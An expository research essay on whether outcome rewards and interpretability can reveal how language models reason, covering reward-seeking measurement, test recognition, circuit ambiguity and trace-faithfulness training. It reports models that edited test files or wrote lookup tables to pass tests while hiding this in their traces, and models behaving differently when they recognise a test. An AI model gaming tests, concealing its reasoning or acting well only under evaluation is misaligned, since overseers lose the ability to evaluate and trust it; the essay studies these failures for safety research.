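If the method works, it should give higher values for models that have learned to exploit their graders. Redwood Research supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. During reinforcement learning, both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files.

On short Python tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how much the use of comprehensions changed when the grader's preference and the other authority's preference swapped. These are the averages over the three opposing authorities:

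| Model | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, which is unrelated to using list comprehensions. A model that had learned only to edit test files would not be expected to adopt the grader's preference for list comprehensions. The increase therefore suggests that the gpt-oss model, at least, had learned something more general about satisfying graders. The smaller increase for Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had learned less from the training. But the documents were about an OpenAI grader and OpenAI's leadership, so they may also have had less effect on a model from another company.

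### What could still be wrong with the measurement

Højmark and colleagues point out that the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, unlike the long projects on which reward-seeking would matter most. The models trained to please a known authority may have learned only surface patterns, which would make them a poor test of whether the method can detect a deeply ingrained preference. An authority the study did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might also influence behaviour more than the grader does.

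Training on documents produces a new model, and the researchers have to assume that only the intended beliefs changed. They didn't compare the model before and after training on a wide range of unrelated prompts. Each rate comes from a single trained copy of the model. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model gave similar rates, from 82% to 86%, but the repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so the true variation could be larger.

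A gap of zero is the hardest result to interpret. A zero or small gap might mean that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on its grader, or only that the model didn't recall the documents. Models could often state the new facts when asked but didn't always recall them while doing a task, and the documents and training recipe needed many revisions before the method worked reliably.

### The attempt with Olmo 3

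This problem matters for the attempt to reproduce the result. In December 2026, vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, which Ai2 has published in versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The project's code, training documents and test outputs are public, so other researchers can check vigji's result in detail, which they can't do for the internal versions of o3.

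One possible reason is model size. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* page lists Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, both much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. A smaller model may represent less clearly what a grader is, or that it has one.

The amount of reinforcement learning could also matter. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compared two 32-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The longer-trained model's output included statements that it might be in a test roughly twice as often. This shows that longer training on checkable answers can change how an Olmo model reasons about its situation. A longer run might therefore also produce more reward-seeking, although noticing a test is different from trying to please its grader.

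Another explanation is that Olmo's graders gave it little reason to become reward-seeking. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, an account by a team member, the coding reward came from running test cases on the model's program. If the tests are good and the model can't change them, the grader rewards nearly what the developer wants, so tracking the grader has little or no advantage under the dominance argument. Redwood's models, by contrast, could edit their tests.

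*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* provides some support for this. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to cheat when cheating increased its reward, and it also became misaligned in other ways. Small size therefore doesn't prevent an Olmo model from learning to cheat. But cheating is different from reward-seeking, and nobody seems to have applied the method with opposed beliefs to that model.

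It would be useful to deliberately train an Olmo 3 model to please its grader, and then measure it with the same documents that vigji used. If the method detected the preference, the original null result would be good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't made Olmo 3 a reward-seeker. If it didn't, the problem would probably be the documents or the recipe. For now, the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning has the effect seen in o3.

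### Policies that recognise the environment

A model can behave differently in different environments without any concept of a grader. It can respond to the wording of a prompt, the available tools or the layout of a website. In the patient example, the policy that earned 0.925 switched cues between environments.

A different problem arises when the model can tell training or testing from real use. Suppose a model keeps its promises whenever the prompt looks like a test, and otherwise breaks them when doing so helps. If every training question looks like a test, the model earns the same reward as one that always keeps its promises.

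Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem. Let h be the interaction so far, and let z be any signal the model can observe that is correlated with being in a test. A hypothesis θ about the model specifies the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of interactions, H_E.
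2. The hypotheses include models whose behaviour can depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, imply the same behaviour on H_E but different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no test limited to H_E can distinguish θ from θ′. The proof writes the probability of an observed interaction as an average, over the possible values of z during the test, of

P(first prompt) · π_θ(first action | …, z) · P(second prompt | …) · π_θ(second action | …, z) · …

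The evaluator's prompts have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so do the model's actions. The probability of the data is the product of these probabilities, so the data have the same distribution under both hypotheses.

Almost all of this follows from the finite set of interactions. An evaluator can't distinguish two hypotheses that agree on everything it can see, and the proof doesn't use the second assumption. In the parity example, checking four of the eight inputs left 16 functions that fit, and none of them had to recognise a test. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that a finite evaluation is enough for such hypotheses to exist, unless other assumptions determine how the model behaves outside the evaluation.

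By the same reasoning, no finite set of readings can verify a thermometer. We trust thermometers anyway, because we assume that one which is accurate at 20 and 30 degrees won't be far off at 25. The possibility that a model recognises tests undermines the corresponding assumption that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well in similar situations outside them.

Suppose an evaluator picks 300 requests at random from those that a model will receive in use, and the model handles all of them well. If it behaves the same way in the test as in use, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of requests, even though 300 is a tiny share of all possible requests. But if the model can tell that it's in a test, 300 successes are compatible with failure on every real request. Testing 300,000 requests of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one would give the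 model the same sign that it's in a test.

In principle, an evaluator could therefore distinguish the two hypotheses with a single interaction that lacks the signal, if the two models behave differently enough in it. But it is hard to know which signals the model uses and to remove them.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much the signal can matter. Let I be the mutual information between the signal and the situation, which measures how much the signal reveals about whether the model is in a test or in use. If the two situations are equally likely, the model's behaviour in them can differ by at most

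V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the total variation distance, the largest possible difference in the probability of any set of actions. The information here is in natural units, in which one bit is about 0.69.

Suppose the only signal is a phrase that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real requests. Then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.10, so a model that never breaks a promise in tests breaks one in at most 10% of real interactions. If the phrase appeared in every test and never in real use, the formula would give a limit above 1, which would not constrain V.

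This result is more useful to an evaluator than the theorem, because it gives a reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. But the signal has to include everything the model can observe, such as the topic of the question and how quickly a website responds, and it's hard to measure how much this reveals. The limit is also weak for rare and dangerous behaviour. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the evaluator must reduce I to 0.00005, which corresponds to a single phrase that appears in 50.5% of tests and 49.5% of real requests.

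Current models sometimes recognise tests. In the Olmo 3 study, models almost never mentioned that they might be in a test during the first stage of training, when they learned to predict text. Such remarks became much more common when the models learned to imitate example answers, almost disappeared when they learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and increased again during reinforcement learning. The study also cites work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models look safer than they are when they are aware of being tested.

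The amount of recognition thus depended on the whole sequence of training, not only on the rewards for final answers. These measurements include only the cases in which a model wrote about being tested, so the drop in the middle of training could mean that the models noticed fewer tests, or that they noticed just as many but mentioned them less.

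## Whether examining the model's internals settles the question

A model's writing may not show whether it has noticed a test or how it reached an answer, so an obvious next step is to look inside the model. Anyone with the weights can calculate the model's activations, the numbers its neurons output, for any question, but these numbers have to be interpreted. For example, the three methods for finding the parity of three bits differ in their intermediate results. To tell which method a model uses, an investigator has to decide which activations represent the intermediate result, and the evidence may fit more than one choice.

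### Circuits, mappings and interchange interventions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by finding algorithms in them. They often start by looking for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. To test a circuit, they run it without the rest of the network and check whether it gives the same answers. They then need to map activations to the variables of an algorithm, for example by treating any activation above 0.5 as "true".

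The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits a and b is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here is a network that computes it with four neurons:

| a, b | h₁ = max(0, a + b) | h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) | h₃ = max(0, a − b) | h₄ = max(0, b − a) | h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network answers 1 if the total in the last column is above 0.5. It contains two perfect circuits. Neurons h₁ and h₂ compute "at least one, but not both", while h₃ and h₄ compute "a without b, or b without a". Deleting either pair leaves all four answers unchanged. Someone who found only one circuit would correctly describe one way a network can compute XOR, but would miss that this network also computes it another way.

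An interchange intervention can reveal the omission. The investigator runs the network on a source input, records an activation, and pastes it into a run on a different base input. This is like replacing a trace, but it changes activations instead of text. Suppose the investigator thinks that h₁ stands for "at least one", and pastes its value for 0, 0 into a run on 0, 1. Under the algorithm "at least one, but not both", the output should now be 0. But the network still gets 1 from h₄, so it outputs 1.

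Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the intervention. For h₁ it is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. It would be 100% if the network had only h₁ and h₂.

If the two agree under all the interventions considered, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

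τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, i is an intervention on it, and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same state as running the algorithm with the translated intervention.

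### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues examined whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that the network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with its activations, which gave about 45,500 explanations in total.

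They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 non-redundant mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The experiment was repeated with many networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

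These counts overstate how many different algorithms there are. In one explanation of another XOR network, two neurons computed NAND ("not both") and OR. In a second explanation, the same two neurons computed AND and NOR ("neither"). NAND is the opposite of AND, and NOR is the opposite of OR, so the explanations differ only in which activations are labelled 1. That seems no more important than renumbering the neurons. Other differences in that network were more than relabelling. For example, the OR gate could be in either of two neurons, and an investigator would need to know which one before choosing a neuron to edit.

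### Fewer explanations after training on several tasks

Méloux and colleagues also trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute one to six different gates at once, with a separate output for each. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but the changes beyond four were not statistically significant.

They had expected a decrease because a network that has to compute other gates as well as XOR with the same neurons should use them more efficiently. It has less room for a second route like h₃ and h₄ than a network that computes only XOR.

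This suggests that varied training can help in a way that the parity example did not show. Adding tasks might distinguish methods that always give the same answers, which adding questions could not do, because more tasks would make the methods compete for space. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It considers two networks with similar architectures whose adjacent layers match up to a linear transformation and a shift. If the task is hard enough and the networks make real use of their nonlinear steps, their individual neurons must also match, apart from order and scale.

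However, the effect may not carry over to large language models. They train on far more tasks, but they also have far more neurons, and larger networks had many more explanations in these experiments. Variety also did not reduce every kind of ambiguity. When Méloux and colleagues varied how often the four possible inputs occurred in training, more balanced training led to fewer circuits but made no significant difference to the number of algorithms or mappings.

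### When the mapping can be anything

In the four-neuron example, each variable had its own neuron. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so investigators have to allow more complicated mappings between variables and neurons.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which a network must determine whether two pairs of objects share the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work had found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating the coordinates of a layer so that each new coordinate combined several neurons. The usual method for finding such a rotation is distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

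If any mapping between a circuit and an algorithm is allowed, the circuit can be credited with steps it doesn't carry out separately. Suppose one part of a circuit checks the first pair and another works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair separately. But a new variable defined as "the two parts agree" always shows whether the second pair is the same, so with this relabelling the circuit counts as checking each pair and comparing the results. Changing only the result for the first pair would then require changing the outputs of both parts, which is a good reason to doubt the description.

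Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as tested by interchange interventions. They assume that:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
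- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains enough information to recover the whole input. Suppose a network computes the parity of three bits from left to right, and an investigator tests whether it works from right to left. A complicated mapping can recover the input 110 from a layer's activations, calculate the parity of the last two bits itself, and output the result as if it were a variable in the network. When the investigator changes that variable, the mapping can convert the new value into activations that produce the answer the right-to-left algorithm would give, so the investigator attributes to the network a calculation that the mapping performed.

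The second assumption matters because information that a network has discarded can rule out some algorithms, even when any mapping is allowed. For example, a layer that kept only the parity of the first two bits and the value of the third would have the same activations for 000 and 110. No mapping could recover the parity of the last two bits from those activations, since that parity is 0 for 000 and 1 for 110. But Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely keep different inputs distinct before training.

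### Which restrictions make the test informative again

Sutter and colleagues tested mappings of different complexity on Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is Ana. The algorithm checks which name is repeated and outputs the other.

| Variables can be | Result |
|---|---|
| Any complicated function of the activations | Perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size |
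| Linear combinations of neurons | Nearly perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model |

The results for linear combinations come from one model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complicated mapping reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage, even before training, so its success doesn't show that the model had learned the algorithm. The accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's performance more closely, as it should if the mapping finds something the model has learned.

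Restricting the test to linear mappings makes it informative, but only if networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that stored sequences in a clearly non-linear form. A test limited to linear mappings could miss variables like those.

Another option is to require the mapping to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. The requirement is sensible because a mapping that only memorises names doesn't describe a general procedure. Another easy check is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network means little.

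None of these restrictions guarantees a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues tied each variable to particular neurons, a strong restriction, and still found many explanations.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this view themselves, noting that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, with different underlying entities but the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree about the effects of every intervention, a safety team would seem to lose nothing by choosing either.

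Investigators test only some interventions, and explanations that agree on those may disagree on others. An explanation of the four-neuron network that mentions only h₁ and h₂ correctly predicts every answer, but it wrongly predicts that deleting those neurons would stop the network from computing XOR. Someone trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model could make the same mistake.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that disabling neurons can change a language model's answers even when there is no sign that those neurons contain the relevant knowledge. A small Qwen model chose between two possible answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing this to random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rephrased and new questions. However,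 replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from a different capital question had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so there was no sign that they contained anything about a particular city. With only the results from setting neurons to zero, an investigator might have concluded that these neurons contain the model's knowledge of capitals.

Yavuz also asked three models two-step questions, such as who is the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from the question about the main character could change the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". This method changed the answer on 28 of 32 questions across the models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true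 for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative.

If the only aim is to change the answer to "Simba", any of these subsets will do, and the usefulness reply is right. The reply is less convincing if the aim is to predict what the model will do after an untried intervention. An explanation should therefore come with a statement of where it works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes finding the inputs on which an explanation passes every interchange test, instead of reporting one average score.

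### Whether stricter criteria leave one mechanism

One could also reply that most of the rival explanations would fail a more demanding test. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in the language model GPT-2, using the same kind of sentences about two people. They required each circuit to be small and to work with every other connection set to zero, and they penalised new circuits for reusing connections from earlier ones.

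Two circuits, A and B, always chose the right name. A had 1,158 connections and B had 1,289, but they shared only 96. After 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms that are all active in normal use, but one of their results makes this less certain. Removing A's connections leaves 1,193 of B's, yet the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. So B doesn't work as an independent backup. Either B needs the 96 connections it shares with A, or other parts of the model interfere with B unless they are switched off. Circuits that work in isolation show how parts of the model *could* do the task, which may differ from how the whole model does it.

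A stricter criterion did help in another of their experiments, which compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34% under the stricter criterion. This partly supports the reply, because requiring the circuits to match more of the model's behaviour made them more alike, but they still differed in most of their connections.

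In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) suggest that such differences may not matter. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. Some circuits came from sequences of rare words and others from sequences of common words.

The circuits looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words helped almost as much with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Searching again with the same group of words also produced a different circuit. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the search method, which chooses among connections that can replace each other.

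To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues also trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should answer from memory. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the method detected the difference. It could still have missed differences inside a component or between positions in the text.

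These results make non-uniqueness less worrying than the counts from tiny networks suggest, because many different circuits can be partial descriptions of one mechanism. But showing that circuits are interchangeable doesn't reveal what algorithm they carry out, so the hardest of the three targets remains open.

### Whether tiny networks are misleading

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, and that the problem might not appear at larger scales. The 2026 work partly tested this and found that circuits were not unique in GPT-2, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, or in the models Yavuz studied, which have up to 1.7 billion. Scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem up to that size.

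For larger models, much more than for XOR, researchers must also decide how detailed an explanation should be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of the same task, but also across different tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, in which case looking for one circuit per task would be a mistake.

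These studies used short tasks, such as choosing a name or copying a word, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on such methods for safety.

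Internal evidence may be more useful for choosing between two specific hypotheses than for finding the one true algorithm. Suppose we want to know whether a model adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time or uses the formula n(n+1)/2. A model that adds them one at a time needs a running total, which is 1,275 after the first 50 numbers. An investigator could look for a linear mapping from the model's activations to this total, check it on other sums and on an untrained model, and then change the 1,275 in the activations to 1,285. If the final answer rose from 5,050 to 5,060, that would be strong evidence for a running total, which the formula doesn't use. Failing to find a running total would be weaker evidence for the formula, because the model might store the total in a form that a linear mapping can't detect.

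## Changes to training that would make answers reveal the reasoning

A search for a running total tests a model that somebody has already trained. Developers can also act earlier and change the training, so that two rival mechanisms no longer earn the same reward. The right change depends on which two mechanisms they want to tell apart:

| Rival mechanisms | Smallest change that gives them different expected rewards | What stays open |
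|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or cause | Add questions on which the shortcut leads to a wrong answer | Little, if those questions are common enough and the model can't recognise them |
| Trace used or ignored | Have the answer come from the trace alone, or replace the trace and reward the answer that the replacement implies | How the model produced the trace |
| Memorised cases or composed skills | Keep asking for new combinations of skills | How the model combines the skills |
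| Intended goal or grader's preference | None that gives the intended goal more reward | The whole gap |
| Two algorithms for the same function | None, as long as the reward depends only on the question and the answer | The whole gap |

Breaking a known shortcut takes less than the conditions for invariant prediction, which also have to deal with shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

The gap between the intended goal and the grader's preference remains because tracking a predictable grader never earns less than doing what the developer intended (the dominance argument). But hiding the grader can improve behaviour. In the earlier example with a strict and a lenient grader, if nothing in the prompt shows which grader will score the task, a model whose only goal is reward does best by looking for the rule. It then gives the same answers as a model whose goal is to find the rule, so the reward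 doesn't reveal which goal the model has.

To distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, training has to score something other than the answer, such as an intermediate result or an activation. That score is no longer an outcome reward.

### Answering from the trace alone

To make the final answer depend on the trace, developers can keep the reward on the final answer but have a second model produce that answer. The first model reads the question and writes a trace. The second model sees the trace but not the question, and answers. The grader then marks the second model's answer.

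In the causal graph, the question now affects the answer only through the trace. The only other path between them is blocked because it runs through the reward, which is a collider. By d-separation, the answer is therefore independent of the question given the trace. The design guarantees this independence, whereas the earlier tests had to check for it in the data.

The formula for the average reward changes in one place. The second model's answer probabilities q(y | z) replace p_M(y | x, z), so

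J = Σₓ D(x) Σ_z p_M(z | x) · V(x, z), where V(x, z) = Σ_y q(y | z) · r(x, y).

With an ordinary outcome reward, we could eliminate the trace from the expected reward by summing over traces first. That no longer works because V(x, z), the reward a reader would earn from trace z without seeing the question, differs between traces.

Suppose a model is trained to find the sum from 1 to n, where n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and a second model must give the answer after seeing only the first model's trace. If the first model writes the same irrelevant sentence every time, the second model can be right at most 1% of the time. If the first model uses only K different traces, the average reward is at most K/100, because the second model's answer probabilities for each trace add up to 1. An average reward of 1 therefore requires at least 100 different traces.

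One design rewards a model when a second model can find the answer using the first model's trace. This guarantees that the second model uses the trace and that the trace contains enough to find the answer, but the trace doesn't have to contain any reasoning. A model that recalls the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 can just write "The answer is 5050." Even when a trace does contain reasoning, the design doesn't determine how the first model produced it. The model could have worked out the answer silently and then written the trace as a justification.

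It also doesn't show whether the first model would use its own trace if it could see the question again when answering. In the one-bit example, the chain, the fork and the hidden cause all produce a trace that is right 90% of the time, so a second model that copies the bit from the trace would get an average reward of 0.9 with any of them.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, calls a similar chain the strongest form of *behavioural* faithfulness, the kind an observer can assess from traces. Claims about the model's intermediate computations concern *mechanistic* faithfulness and require interventions.

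### What happened when models lost sight of the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write a trace with the question in view, then predict the answer from the trace alone. The same network did both. Its reward was the log-probability it gave to the right answer, minus the log-probability the original model gave to that answer after writing its own trace. This is close to an outcome reward, because nobody scored the steps, but it uses the probability of the right answer instead of marking one answer right or wrong.

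Training with the question hidden raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%. A comparison model that could still see the question reached 63.3%. The training algorithm may explain some of this gap, since two simpler algorithms that also hid the question reached about 62%. Hiding the question made almost no difference on additions of fifteen numbers (98% compared with 97%), but it lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 13 percentage points. All the training cost about $20,000.

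Before training, the model listed the numbers in an addition in its traces and gave a wrong total. Afterwards it added them one at a time, writing 6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the traces use a private code, in which odd wording stands for the answer. Training penalised drift from the original model's style, and Llama's traces also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is much weaker. This is good evidence against a sophisticated code, but not against a trace that simply states the answer, because GPT-2 can also read "The answer is 5050". Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the model could in principle find the answer while reading the question and write the explanation afterwards.

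Damaging the traces usually reduced accuracy more when the model couldn't see the question, by an extra 25 percentage points on a set of science questions. Much of this difference follows from the test's design, because a model that can reread the question can rely on it when its trace is damaged. The test therefore doesn't show that the two models reason differently when their traces are intact.

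An older method, the prover–verifier training of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), also used a second model. A small verifier learned to judge solutions, and a stronger prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. The verifier received the problem as well as the solution, so it had information from outside the solution.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three "listener" models that could also see the question continued it to an answer. The reward was the number of these nine continuations that agreed with the original model's answer. Because the listeners saw the question, they might agree on an easy one even if the trace were empty. The reward also counted agreement on wrong answers, so it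 wasn't an outcome reward.

For Qwen3-14B, this reward made admissions of a planted hint about 4 percentage points more common but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Training on correct answers alone did roughly the opposite. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained for agreement first and then fine-tuned the model on the final answers, admissions rose by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8. The extra models require more computation only during training.

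### Replacing the trace before the model answers

Developers can also let the model answer for itself after they swap or corrupt its trace. If they choose the replacement without regard to the question, the question no longer influences the trace, so any dependence of the answer on the replacement must come from the trace's effect on the answer.

If the question asks for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, but the experimenter pastes in a trace for the sum from 1 to 10, a model that follows the trace answers 55 and a model that ignores it answers 5050. Which of these mechanisms the training favours depends on which answer earns the reward.

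- **Rewarding 5050** keeps the score a pure outcome reward, but it favours models that ignore or correct the trace.
- **Rewarding 55** favours models that use the trace. The score now depends on the trace, so it isn't an outcome reward, and it trains the model to give a wrong answer to the question.

With random swaps among the hundred sums, a model that ignores the trace would match the trace's answer only 1% of the time, so the second reward clearly separates the two mechanisms. Neither reward determines how the model writes its own traces, because the experimenter supplied the ones used here.

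In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) started some of Qwen3-4B's traces with a step that contained one error and rewarded the right answer to the question. The trained model solved 24% of 100 problems with a flawed start, compared with 19% after ordinary outcome training, and both models solved 41% of normal problems. The difference on flawed starts could easily be chance. If the effect is real, the model has learned to correct its trace, which is useful but makes the answer depend less on what the trace says. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses the same design for safety. It starts traces with unsafe reasoning and bases the reward only on the request and the final response, so the model has to override the trace to earn a high reward.

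*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) describes a training method that changes an operator in the trace, such as a minus to a plus, and penalises the model if its answer probabilities stay the same. In the paper's example, 20 − 8 becomes 20 + 8. An ordinary model still answers 12, while a model trained this way answers 28. On GSM8K, the share of right answers that changed after such an edit rose from 22.4% to 85.1%, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The method added 8.7% to training overhead.

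This is strong evidence that training can make answers sensitive to the trace, but an answer can be sensitive to the trace without following it. The penalty is just as low if the model answers 7 instead of 28, and it is also low if the model detects the contradiction with the question and becomes uncertain.

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and fine-tuned it on the continuations in which the original answer had become less probable. Their measure of the reasoning's influence on the answer rose for all three models on all three test sets. They report no significant loss of accuracy, but in their results for Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K and rose from 77% to 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions.

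The two methods also measure different things. Zhang points out that the causal effect of a step depends on what replaces it and on how the attempt continues. The same step might have a large effect if the replacement is an irrelevant fact and a very small one if it is a slightly wrong calculation.

### Keeping the reward and changing the update

Jia, Benton and Easley change how training turns a reward into new weights. Their method is still outcome-only because it leaves the attempts and the reward unchanged. In one version, the answer's tokens can't attend to the question while the algorithm calculates the update. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights.

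Blocking attention to the question is less strict than deleting it, because the model could still attend to the question when it processed the trace's tokens, so their activations can contain information that the words don't. In Viteri and colleagues' design, the model has only the words of the trace to answer from.

In the arithmetic task with a professor's guess, the altered updates made the model mention the guess in its trace much more often than ordinary training did. To test whether these mentions affected the answer, the experimenters changed the guess either in the question or in the trace. After ordinary training, the answer responded mostly to changes in the question, while after training with CoT Gradient it responded at least about as much to changes in the trace.

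Models were also trained to repair code, with a reward for passing tests they could see. The models learned to write lookup tables of the expected results. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary updates, the traces almost never revealed the lookup table. CoT Gradient made the models reveal it much more often, but they still cheated.

A third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, using either CoT Gradient or ordinary updates. When later given wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after either kind of training. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces that led to the hinted answer at least referred to the hint. With ordinary updates, such references became less common as training went on. Accuracy on normal questions was the same. Because both kinds of training used the same reward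 and earned similar scores, this is good evidence that an outcome reward doesn't determine the trace's role in producing the answer, and that the update rule can influence that role.

Blocking attention was impractical in the mathematics experiment because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the text's length. CoT Gradient needs fewer resources because it works with the usual fast methods for computing attention.

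### Questions with something changed

Counterfactual questions change part of an original question and ask what follows. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) starts from questions such as "Is 6 divisible by 2?" and changes the premise. One could, for example, add 1 to the 6 first. The paper concludes that a model which understands the change and works out its consequence has learned the causal structure "at least behaviorally". If developers simply add such questions to training and score the answers, the reward still can't distinguish between reasoning processes that give the same answers to every training question.

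*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses counterfactual questions to train how a model writes its reasoning trace. A second model reads the question, the trace and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer if the question were slightly different. Training favours traces that lead to correct predictions. For example, if a user's opinion changed the model's answer, a trace that includes this fact lets the second model predict the answer without that opinion. Because the score depends on the content of the trace, it isn't an outcome reward.

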